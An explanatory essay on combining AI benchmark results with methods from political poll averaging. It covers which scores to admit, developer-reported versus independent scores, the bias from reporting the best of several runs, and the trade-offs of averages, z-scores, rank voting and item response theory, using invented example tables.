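# Combining AI evaluation results with methods from poll averaging

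## What AI evaluation results and poll averages are

AI companies and outside testers measure AI models by giving them fixed sets of tasks and scoring the answers. A new model may get a dozen or so scores at release or in the following weeks, from the company itself, independent testers and public ranking sites. Buyers and regulators usually want one comparison between the new model and its rivals. The scores do not provide this directly, because different people ran different tests in different ways, and the rivals have often been scored on a different set of tests.

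Readers of political polls face much the same problem. Poll averagers address it by collecting the polls of a race, deciding how much to trust each one, correcting for firms that consistently lean in one direction, and publishing a running estimate. Their rules are explicit, and elections have repeatedly tested them. Whether the same rules would work for AI evaluation results depends on how similar the two kinds of data are.

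### How an AI model gets its scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of difficult science questions with four answer choices each, and a model's result is the percentage it answers correctly. A score is one model's result on one benchmark, as one evaluator measured it under stated settings. The evaluator is whoever ran the test, such as a testing company, a research institute, the benchmark's authors or the model's developer. If the developer ran the test, the result is a developer-reported score. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores.

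The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and grades its answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out in *Why benchmarking is hard* that harnesses matter even for a test as simple as GPQA Diamond. Its questions and answers never change, but testers usually rebuild the test in their own software, so the instructions around each question can differ. Grading rules can also change a score. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and under that rule an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

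Newer benchmarks are far more complicated to run. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a model works through long business projects in a sealed computing environment without internet access, taking up to 500 turns per task. Panels of other AI models grade the work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If two evaluators each built a test like this from the same task descriptions, their scores could differ for many reasons.

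Evaluators also get different results on simple tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, across 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because benchmark administrators often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The problem persists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a mid-2026 audit, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

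Most scores have no second measurement to check them against, and where there is one, it disagrees about half the time. Developers' own comparisons don't solve this problem. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that 22 had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight had rerun the rival models under one common setup, and only eight included any third-party test.

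Several organisations combine the scores into an index, which gives each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI uses results from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and developer reports. Epoch AI counts 41 benchmarks in the index and links them through models that took more than one of them. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of only nine evaluations, all of which the company runs itself under one standard setup.

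Visitors to Arena's website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests, similar to the Elo system used in chess. The ratings therefore reflect which answers people prefer, without using an answer key.

### How a poll average works

An opinion poll asks a sample of people a question, such as whether they approve of the president, and reports the percentages. A different sample would give slightly different percentages, and so would a different polling firm, since firms differ in how they reach people and how they correct for those who do not respond. A poll average is an estimate of public opinion computed from many such polls. The simplest version treats all polls alike and relies on their errors to cancel. *How time and pollster history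 affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) places this simple average at one end of a range, with the heavily adjusted averages of news organisations and forecasters at the other.

Silver Bulletin, the forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, adjusts its poll averages heavily and has published its method. It collects nearly every professional poll and weights each one by the firm's track record and openness, the sample size and how recent the poll is. It then adjusts for house effects, the persistent differences between one firm's results and those of others measuring the same thing, and smooths the result over time.

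Three made-up polls of presidential approval, all from the same week, show the steps:

| Pollster | Approve | Weight | Usual gap from other firms | Approve after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 44% | 2 | 0 | 44% |
| Q | 46% | 1 | 0 | 46% |
| R | 51% | 1 | +4 | 48% |

The plain average of the three polls, 44, 46 and 51, is 47.0. Pollster P has a larger sample and a better record, so its poll counts double, and the weighted average is (2 × 44 + 46 + 51) / 4 = 46.25. Pollster R's results are usually 4 points higher than everyone else's. The averager has seen only a moderate number of R's polls and does not fully trust that figure, so it subtracts 3 points instead of 4, which gives (2 × 44 + 46 + 48) / 4 = 45.5. If the average published a week ago was 46.5 and the averager gives it the same weight as the new one, it will publish 46.0.

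The last step is cruder here than in practice. Silver Bulletin fits a curve through the polls over time and chooses the curve's stiffness by checking which settings best predict the next two weeks of polls. It also repeats the house-effect step several times, because the average and the adjustments depend on each other. Still, the steps here account for a full point of difference between the naive answer and the published one, in a set of polls that looked unremarkable.

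Averaging polls removes errors that differ from firm to firm, but if all the firms miss in the same direction, so does the average. Poll averaging earned its reputation in the 2008 US election, when Silver and others called about 49 of the 50 states correctly. *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025), an essay on a statistics blog, gives most of the credit to the polls, which happened to be very accurate.

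### Matching the two

The parts correspond fairly neatly:

| Polling | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Pollster | Evaluator |
| Poll | Score |
| Survey question | Benchmark |
| Public opinion | Capability |
| Poll average | Index |

Polls and AI evaluation results both need consistent naming before they can be combined. Silver Bulletin lists a poll under the firm that conducted it, not the broadcaster that paid for it, so Fox News polls appear under Beacon Research/Shaw & Co. Similarly, Reuel and colleagues had to build a list of model aliases before comparing results, because the same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" depending on who reports it.

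As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have proposed poll averaging for AI evaluation under that name. The most direct borrowing from survey research is in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). Its framework, Total Evaluation Error, is named after total survey error, the principle that every stage of a survey, not only sampling, can introduce error. On 141 questions from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge from a panel of three accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Judges' disagreements over particular questions accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. An evaluator could reduce this variance by adding judges to its own pipeline, but a poll averager has to reconcile results from evaluators who work separately.

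*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) is probably the closest work to poll averaging in substance, though it doesn't use polling terms. It puts a wide range of developer-reported scores on a common scale and gives less weight to benchmarks that closely resemble one another, so that listing the same test twice does not make it count twice. For the same purpose, Silver Bulletin caps the total weight of a firm that publishes a new poll every day and divides that weight among the firm's polls. Lin and Lin's approach draws on educational testing and the mathematics of similarity, and the ECI also has its roots in educational testing. Neither has the methods pollsters use to adjust for who produced a result, such as ratings based on past accuracy or a standing correction for firms whose results tend to favor one side.

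### Where the match is weakest

Pollsters whose results are averaged together ask nearly the same question. Silver Bulletin's average for congressional elections mixes two wordings, one about which party's candidate people will vote for and one about which party they want to control Congress, and treats the answers as interchangeable. Benchmark scores can't be treated this way, because a 60 on one benchmark is unrelated to a 60 on another. The nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index include a pass rate on 66 tasks in a computer terminal, a score on 3,000 factual questions that partly depends on how rarely the model makes things up, and an Elo rating for office work.

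Models also lack scores on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the ECI, notes that two models can be compared directly only if both were tested on the same benchmark, and often they were not. The score table, the grid of models by benchmarks from which an index is computed, is mostly blank. Lin and Lin compiled one from developers' reports that covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, and 10.3% of its cells contain a score.

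Campaigns commission polls of their own races, and for its congressional average, Silver Bulletin assumes that such a poll favors its sponsor by about 1.7 points until the polling firm's record shows otherwise. AI developers likewise report scores for their own models, and these make up a much larger share of the evidence than campaign polls do. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they publish, and relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to dilute the effect.

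Independent evaluators also have ties to developers. Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, including the labs whose models it ranks, according to its *FAQ*. Google DeepMind funded the ECI's founding paper and some of its researchers helped to write it, though Epoch AI says that the index is its own independent product. AA-Briefcase is graded by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it also ranks, and Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three graders to limit favouritism. These ties do not prove that any score is biased, but they make it harder to classify evaluators as partisan or neutral than it is to classify pollsters by their clients.

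The hardest difference to get around is that AI evaluations have no election result to be checked against. In September 2026, a University of New Hampshire poll had Chris Pappas 13 points ahead in the Democratic primary for the US Senate. He won by 32, as Morris (2026) reported the next morning in *All polls are models now*. Three days after the midterm elections of 3 November, Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reported two separate gradings of the forecasters, one by his own site and one by the newspaper. A pollster's rating is based on many such comparisons. When Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch measured 55%, no later event could show which figure was nearer the truth, or whether one true figure existed at all.

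### Three invented models

A small data set with invented models and scores illustrates these difficulties. Each score is the percentage of tasks a model answered correctly on an easy or a hard benchmark. A dash means nobody reported a score.

| Model | Easy benchmark, independent tester | Easy benchmark, developer | Hard benchmark, independent tester | Hard benchmark, developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
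| A | 81.8 | 87.0 | – | – |
| B | 88.1 | – | 62.2 | – |
| C | 73.1 | 80.2 | – | 47.5 |

The obvious approach is to average each model's available scores. Model A gets (81.8 + 87.0) / 2 = 84.4, Model B gets (88.1 + 62.2) / 2 = 75.2, and Model C gets (73.1 + 80.2 + 47.5) / 3 = 66.9. Model A looks best by about 9 points.

This is wrong, because the data were built so that B is the most capable of the three. A leads partly because its developer reported a score on the easy benchmark 5.2 points above the independent tester's. The larger reason is that A has no score on the hard benchmark, which lowered B's average by 13 points. With only its easy-benchmark scores, B would have averaged 88.1 and ranked first.

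Model C is harder to assess. Its developer's score on the easy benchmark is 7.1 points above the independent one, which is a reason to doubt the developer's 47.5 on the hard benchmark. No independent tester has run C on the hard benchmark, so the right correction is unknown. Only the independent test on the easy benchmark has scores for all three models, with B first at 88.1, A second at 81.8 and C third at 73.1. Relying on that test alone would mean discarding the other four of the seven scores, including every score on the hard benchmark.

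## Which results to admit

The first step, before weighting or correcting any scores, is to decide which ones to include. Three of the seven scores in the invented data set came from the models' own developers. Poll averagers keep the polls that campaigns pay for, although excluding such results may look more cautious. They exclude little overall, and they don't exclude firms for being inaccurate.

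### What poll averagers keep out

Silver Bulletin aims to include every professionally conducted poll, with a few exceptions. It bans firms that it knows or suspects have faked data. It leaves out polls that amateurs commission on do-it-yourself platforms such as Google Surveys, though professionals may use the same platforms. It also leaves out "polls" that blend or smooth their data with MRP, a technique that uses a statistical model to estimate opinion in groups with few interviews. Finally, it leaves out polls that give voters loaded information before asking for their choice (its example is telling them that Republicans hate puppies). It includes campaigns' internal polls if they pass the same tests.

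FiftyPlusOne, the polling site that Morris runs, explained in August 2026 that it does not require pollsters to be accurate, because its models can compensate for inaccuracy, but that it does require them to show that their data are real. It gave this explanation when it banned The Public Sentiment Institute, which had admitted moving some respondents from one candidate in a Florida primary to another because the first candidate's support looked implausibly high. FiftyPlusOne removed all of the firm's polls. It also suspended Patriot Polling, which had not answered questions about possible undisclosed work for campaigns, but it kept that firm's old polls and relabelled them as partisan.

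That same month, a company called Median Strategies admitted to inventing its polls. Campaigns and news outlets had already spread the numbers, according to PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*, but the major aggregators had left them out. FiftyPlusOne had asked the company about its methods and received no reply.

The rule against modelled polls needs more defending, since a good model can be more accurate than a bad poll. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that a poll gathers new data, while a model only predicts what a poll would find. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) adds that simulated respondents tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging can't cancel them. Their answers draw on overlapping sources, sometimes including earlier polls, so 50,000 simulated respondents provide no more information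 about the public than 500. If later simulations then learn from averages that contain earlier ones, the results no longer reflect public opinion.

### The AI equivalents

| Polling rule | Corresponding AI result | Admit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban suspected fabricators | A score that nobody can trace to an actual run | No |
| Exclude hobbyist polls | A run without a documented setup | No |
| Exclude modelled polls | An index value, or a score predicted from other scores | No |
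| Exclude leading questions | A test whose answers the model has already seen | No |
| Admit partisan polls | A developer-reported score | Yes, with a label |
| Combine versions of one poll | Several scores from one evaluator for the same model and benchmark | Yes, as one entry |

An averager should combine the underlying test scores rather than existing indices, because indices can overlap. The ECI includes Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the Intelligence Index includes other versions of the same three tests (HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0). Averaging the two indices would count these tests twice, and the overlap would not be visible in the result.

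Some results are modelled but still contain new data, much as a poll does after the pollster has weighted the responses. For example, the ECI uses METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, runs many tasks itself and fits a curve to the results.

The rule about leading questions also applies well to AI evaluations. If a benchmark's answers leaked into a model's training data, or the model can look them up during the test, the score partly measures the model's access to the answers.

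The hobbyist rule works poorly for AI evaluations because individuals maintain some widely used benchmarks. The ECI, for example, includes a writing test named after its maintainer, Lech Mazur. An amateur who publishes a run's code and transcripts gives an averager more to check than a company that publishes only a percentage. Averagers of AI scores should admit only documented results, whoever produced them.

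An AI index can admit developer-reported scores for the same reason that polling averages admit campaign polls. An averager can estimate a source's usual lean and subtract some of it, but it can't recover a result it excluded. Without developers' scores, Model C would have no result on the hard benchmark. Silver Bulletin may automatically classify a supposedly neutral firm as partisan if the firm has a history of undisclosed partisan work. An AI index could likewise treat a score of unknown origin as developer-reported.

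### How the two indices choose

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a list generated from the ECI's configuration, now shows 264 models and 59 benchmarks, not 41. Only 57 of the benchmarks are distinct, because the list counts the old and corrected versions of two FrontierMath benchmarks separately. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and gets results for 14 from developers' reports. The pool has been growing quickly. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven of Epoch's latest additions fed into the index.

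Nearly all of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are older tests, such as the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K. Epoch AI added older tests to widen the range of difficulty. Developers' figures on the newer tests therefore matter less than the three-way mix suggests. GPQA Diamond is on Epoch's own list, so the ECI presumably uses the 55% that Epoch measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Anthropic's 65%.

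Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how able a model is. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme ones. Epoch also drops models from before 2023, which have too few results. These rules make the published values more stable, but they leave out a new model when readers most want a number for it, before enough results have come in. All three invented models would fail, since A has results on one benchmark and B and C on two each. Silver Bulletin's averages handle sparse data by widening the error bars, and an AI index could do more of that too.

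Epoch rescales two kinds of score before using them. The first correction is for guessing. If blind guessing scores g, the rescaled score is

rescaled = (raw − g) / (1 − g).

On a test with four answer choices, g is 0.25, so a raw score of 55% becomes 40%, a raw score of 65% becomes 53%, and a 10-point disagreement between two evaluators becomes 13 points. The rescaling also affects eligibility, because a raw score on such a test must fall between 32.5% and 92.5% to count towards the four.

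The second correction is for benchmarks with known errors, such as the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision changed 128 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%), correcting 123 and removing 5. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it changed 19 of 50 (38%), correcting 12 and removing 7; Epoch uses 40% for that tier. For models with only a first-version score on Tiers 1–3, Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score, so a raw 40% becomes 70%. If a model has scores on both versions, only the new one counts.

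This is a sensible way to keep old results, but it assumes that a model scores zero on the faulty problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of the sound problems and matches the faulty answer key on 10% of the rest. Its raw score is 0.57 × 60 + 0.43 × 10 = 38.5%, which the correction turns into 67.5% instead of 60%. Rerunning the model on the corrected version would avoid this error, if the model is still available.

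Artificial Analysis avoids most of these admission questions because it runs every test itself. This is a large advantage because it removes differences between evaluators from the comparison. It repeats some tests three or five times and averages the attempts. It retries a failed request up to 30 times, manually reviews questions that still fail, and withholds a result if persistent technical failures affected it.

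The drawback is that the index depends on nine tests and one evaluator. If the company's harness handles a particular model badly, the index has no results from other evaluators that could reveal the mistake. It is more like one firm's carefully run survey than a poll average. Running every test is also expensive. Epoch AI relies on outside leaderboards partly because it would cost too much to run some of the tests itself.

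### When one model has several scores

Evaluators often test a model more than once on the same benchmark, for example at several levels of thinking effort, which control how much reasoning the model does before answering. The ECI takes the highest score across these settings and across the companies that host the model, provided the name and release date match.

Silver Bulletin has the same problem when a firm publishes several versions of a poll. It first looks for the version closest to what it wants to measure. For congressional elections it prefers likely voters to registered voters, and registered voters to all adults; for presidential approval it reverses the order. It averages the versions only if they differ in some other way, such as the turnout model.

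Taking the highest score creates a bias, which is easiest to see when all the runs are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and each run has a standard error of 2.5 points, about what 400 questions give if the model has an even chance on each. Two independent runs will differ by 2.8 points on average. The higher one lies half that distance, 1.4 points, above the truth. With more runs the bonus grows:

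| Runs | Average bonus in standard errors | Average bonus in points | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 51.4% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.6 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.6 | 53.6% |

So a model with eight runs would beat an equally good model with one run by 3.6 points on average. The bonus is smaller if the runs' errors are correlated, as they are when the runs use the same questions. If half of the variance is common to all runs, the bonus falls to about 0.71 of its size, and four runs add 1.8 points instead of 2.6.

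The same thing happens on any leaderboard, where the top model got there partly by being luckier than the others. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, using results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, re-ranked the models, and measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling for the smaller sample, they estimated that luck added 0.9 points to the scores of the two models tied at 79.2%. The median improvement in the top score in 2025 was 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates of the effect ran from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

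A developer can also get the bonus deliberately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena's leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, when some companies could choose which results to publish. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average.

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed a related experiment with identical copies of one model. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the copies' ratings, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was within the expected noise. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the copies differed, but it doesn't justify publishing only the best result, because that selects for favorable noise. Publishing only the 1069 would put the model 7.5 points above the average of the two.

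There is still a good case for the maximum. Epoch wants to capture the upper end of what each model can do, and a model at high effort may really be much better than the same model at low effort. Averaging the two would then describe a model that nobody uses. The table below compares the rules for two settings, each with a standard error of 2.5 points and independent noise. It gives the average error in estimating the better setting's true score:

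| True gap between settings | Error of the average | Error of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.4 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 5 | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| 10 | −5.0 | 0.0 |

The rules do equally badly at a gap of about 1.5 points. Above that, the maximum does much better, so Epoch's choice looks right for real differences in thinking effort. It is harder to defend for hosting companies, where the true gaps should often be small. Taking the maximum protects against broken runs, since a fault in the setup usually lowers a score. But it also keeps any score that is too high, for instance because the model found the answers online.

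An index can get most of the benefit without the bonus by choosing the setting in advance. Silver Bulletin decides to prefer likely-voter results before it sees them. An AI index could use a rule such as "the highest effort available, averaged over all runs at that effort". Epoch already does part of this by averaging repeated runs on its own tests. The maximum then applies only across settings, and to much less noisy numbers.

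An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which setting is best can pick it on some of the questions and score it on the rest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to give developers who try many prompts a procedure for reporting results. It distinguishes which version scored best on the test from what performance to expect on new questions. In the paper's experiments, the winner's score was sometimes too high, and reporting it could change whether tuning appeared worthwhile. The method requires results for individual questions, so an index that collects only percentages can't use it.

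None of this applies when two separate evaluators disagree. A poll averager would enter Model A's 81.8 from the independent tester and 87.0 from its developer as two polls, not as versions of one result. On the easy benchmark, B leads A by 6.3 points if only independent scores count, by 3.7 if the index averages the two evaluators, and by 1.1 if it takes the higher score. All seven invented scores should be entered separately and labeled by source.

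### What to record with each score

These rules work only if someone has recorded how each score was produced. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common format for doing so. Each record includes the source and whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the record. It also includes the exact model, how the evaluator accessed it, generation settings such as temperature, and what the metric means. An optional second file contains the answers to individual questions.

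The definition of the metric can matter as much as the settings. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if the evaluator divides the total error by the number of tokens, and 8.79 if the evaluator divides it by the number of words.

By May 2026 the project's public repository held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 model names and 2,273 benchmarks. It accepts incomplete records, which is useful because most existing results lack some of the settings. It also keeps conflicting results as valid records. For example, an early LLaMA model has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because evaluators used different harnesses. This is the right approach for an archive, but it leaves whoever builds an index to choose which results to use.

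The repository's data still need a lot of cleaning. Its list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which would move up to second place if merged. Papers often include results from other papers, and about 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website built around academic papers, so an averager should expect duplicate scores. None of the main fields records how many settings an evaluator tried and left out, although the size of the best-of-several bonus depends on that number.

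For each score, then, an index builder should:

1. Trace it to an actual run by a named evaluator, and leave it out if that proves impossible.
2. Reject index values, predicted scores and copies of results that are already in the table.
3. Check whether the model could have seen the answers.
4. Record the evaluator's relation to the developer, and treat the score as developer-reported if the relation is unclear.
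5. Record the model version, host, thinking effort, tools and harness, and mark anything unknown as unknown.
6. Record the benchmark version, the number of tasks and the metric, and keep the raw score alongside any rescaled one.
7. Where one evaluator has several scores, choose the setting by a rule fixed in advance, average the runs under it, and note how many settings the evaluator tried.
8. Keep scores from different evaluators as separate entries.
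9. Decide all of this before looking at how it changes the ranking.

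## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Poll averagers have no procedure for putting different benchmarks on one scale, because polls of one race already share a scale. Index builders have instead borrowed methods from voting theory and from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams.

### A fixed weighted average

The simplest method is to pick some benchmarks, run every model on all of them, and average the results with weights chosen in advance. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index works this way. Artificial Analysis gives each of four categories 25% and divides that among the evaluations inside it:

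| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What goes into the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Elo rating, converted to a fraction |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives met, or zero if the model breaks a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of attempts that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Weighted marks, or zero if a blocking check fails |
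| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of attempts passed |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Share of attempts passed |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Share of problems solved |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |
| | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 5% | 1 minus the hallucination rate |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |

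These fractions all run from 0 to 1, but they aren't in the same units. GDP.pdf, for example, sets tasks on long documents and grades each answer against about 13 criteria. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it will meet all of them in about 52% of attempts, which adds 2.6 points to its index. Artificial Analysis also publishes the average share of criteria met. The same answers would score 95% on that measure and add 4.75 points.

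The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring rule. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index uses 40 of them, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset. A model that solves ten more problems leads it by 14 points on the full set and 25 on the subset. Dropping the easy problems therefore increased the benchmark's influence on the index by about 75%, though its weight stayed at 10%.

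AA-Briefcase doesn't produce a percentage. Judges compare pairs of submissions, and Artificial Analysis turns the outcomes, together with simulated contests based on pass/fail checks, into an Elo rating on which GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1,000. It then converts the rating:

fraction = (rating − 500) / 2000, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1.

GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25, which is worth 3.75 index points, and a model rated 1,400 gets 0.45, worth 6.75. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means winning ten contests out of eleven. Here it is worth 3 index points, the same as 20 percentage points on FrontierCode. This conversion depends on the 2,000 in the formula. If Artificial Analysis had chosen 1,000, the same lead would be worth 6 points.

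Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so models added later don't change old index values. But ratings from different months are based on different opponents, and Elo ratings depend on the mix of opponents in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents, the strongest of which beats the weakest 90% of the time. When the pool contains ten copies of the middle agent, the fitted ratings imply that the strongest beats the weakest only 63% of the time.

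A fixed average requires a complete score table. Model A came out ahead of B in the naive average mostly because of a gap in the table. Artificial Analysis can guarantee a complete table, but an averager who collects other people's scores can't. The benchmarks must also stay useful. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, meaning that leading models scored so high that it no longer separated them. Each such replacement starts a new scale, and scores from the old one don't carry over.

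### Standardised scores

If benchmarks with widely spread scores have too much influence on an index, its builder can convert each benchmark's scores to z-scores by subtracting the mean of all the models' scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a model is above or below the average. A more drastic option is to keep only the models' ranks.

Three more invented models, with complete scores on three benchmarks, show how badly these methods can disagree:

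| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean score | Mean z-score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 90 | 60 | **76.7** | −0.25 | 2.33 |
| Y | 40 | 95 | 61 | 65.3 | **+0.18** | 2.00 |
| Z | 45 | 91 | 62 | 66.0 | +0.07 | **1.67** |

X wins on mean score, Y on z-scores and Z on ranks. I would trust the mean here, because X's 35-point lead on Benchmark 1 is far too large to be noise, whereas all three scores on Benchmark 3 lie within 2 points. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, Benchmark 3 gives almost no evidence about the order of the models. Standardising still gives those 2 points as much weight as the 40-point spread on Benchmark 1. Ranking does the same, and without Benchmark 3 the three models would tie on ranks.

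Standardising scores can let a small gap on one benchmark offset much of a large gap on another. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five models on nine benchmarks. On PortBench, a private software test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%. On SMT 2025, a set of 58 high-school mathematics problems, Mythos Preview scored 95.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, a gap smaller than the 3.5-point standard error on Mythos Preview's result. After standardising over the five models, GLM-5.2's 2.8-point lead in mathematics cancels more than four-fifths of Mythos Preview's 38-point lead in software.

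A model's z-score also depends on which other models are in the table. Adding a weak fourth model with scores of 20, 50 and 30 to the invented table changes the mean z-scores of X, Y and Z to +0.84, +0.34 and +0.37. Their order changes from Y, Z, X to X, Z, Y. An index builder who uses z-scores should at least fix the reference group in advance.

### Ranks and votes

Ranking methods treat each benchmark as a voter that lists the models from best to worst. *MMTEB* (2025), which tests models that turn text into numbers for search and classification, ranks them by Borda count. A model earns one point for every rival it beats on each task, which gives the same order as sorting the models by their mean rank across tasks. Ranking methods don't require converting units. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with an invented pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis,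 whose results have no common unit.

The obvious alternative to Borda is majority rule, under which one model beats another if it does better on more benchmarks. The two can disagree. In the pentathlon, one agent beats each of its two rivals in most events, yet Borda count ties it with one of them. Majority rule can also fail to produce any ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this example in results for MMLU's formal logic questions:

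| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, as are shorter time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this one in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

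Mean ranks can't produce cycles, but as with z-scores, adding a model can change the order of the others. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Similar additions changed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

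The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more models, no rule that uses only rankings can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent order from any possible set of rankings
- put one model above another whenever every benchmark does
- compare two models without regard to any third
- avoid letting a single benchmark dictate the result

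The theorem doesn't apply to a plain average of scores, because the average uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. But averaging assumes that a point on one benchmark is equivalent to a fixed number of points on another.

Capability indices probably suffer less from this than one would expect from the MMLU counts. Gordienko and colleagues mixed accuracy with speed and brevity, which often conflict, and searched for combinations that caused circles. Benchmarks that all measure capability tend to rank models more similarly. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models on four olympiad-style mathematics benchmarks, with 80 attempts at every question. On average, a method ordered only about 3% of model pairs differently from mean accuracy, or roughly 5 to 7 of 190 pairs. A few voting rules and some methods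 that weight questions by difficulty differed much more. With all four benchmarks pooled and one attempt per question instead of 80, even the best methods got about 13 pairs wrong, so the number of attempts usually mattered more than the choice of method.

Rankings of text-embedding models show a similar pattern. In *MTEB-BR* (2026), which tests 93 models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, the same Google model came first by plain mean, mean z-score and Borda count. The models just below it were so close that telling adjacent ones apart would take hundreds of tasks.

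All of this evidence comes from complete or nearly complete tables. Ranks work much worse when most cells are empty, because a model that comes first among three weak models gets the same rank as one that comes first among thirty strong ones.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the sizes of scores and works even when some scores are missing. It estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, so a student who gets hard questions right receives more credit than one who gets easy ones right.

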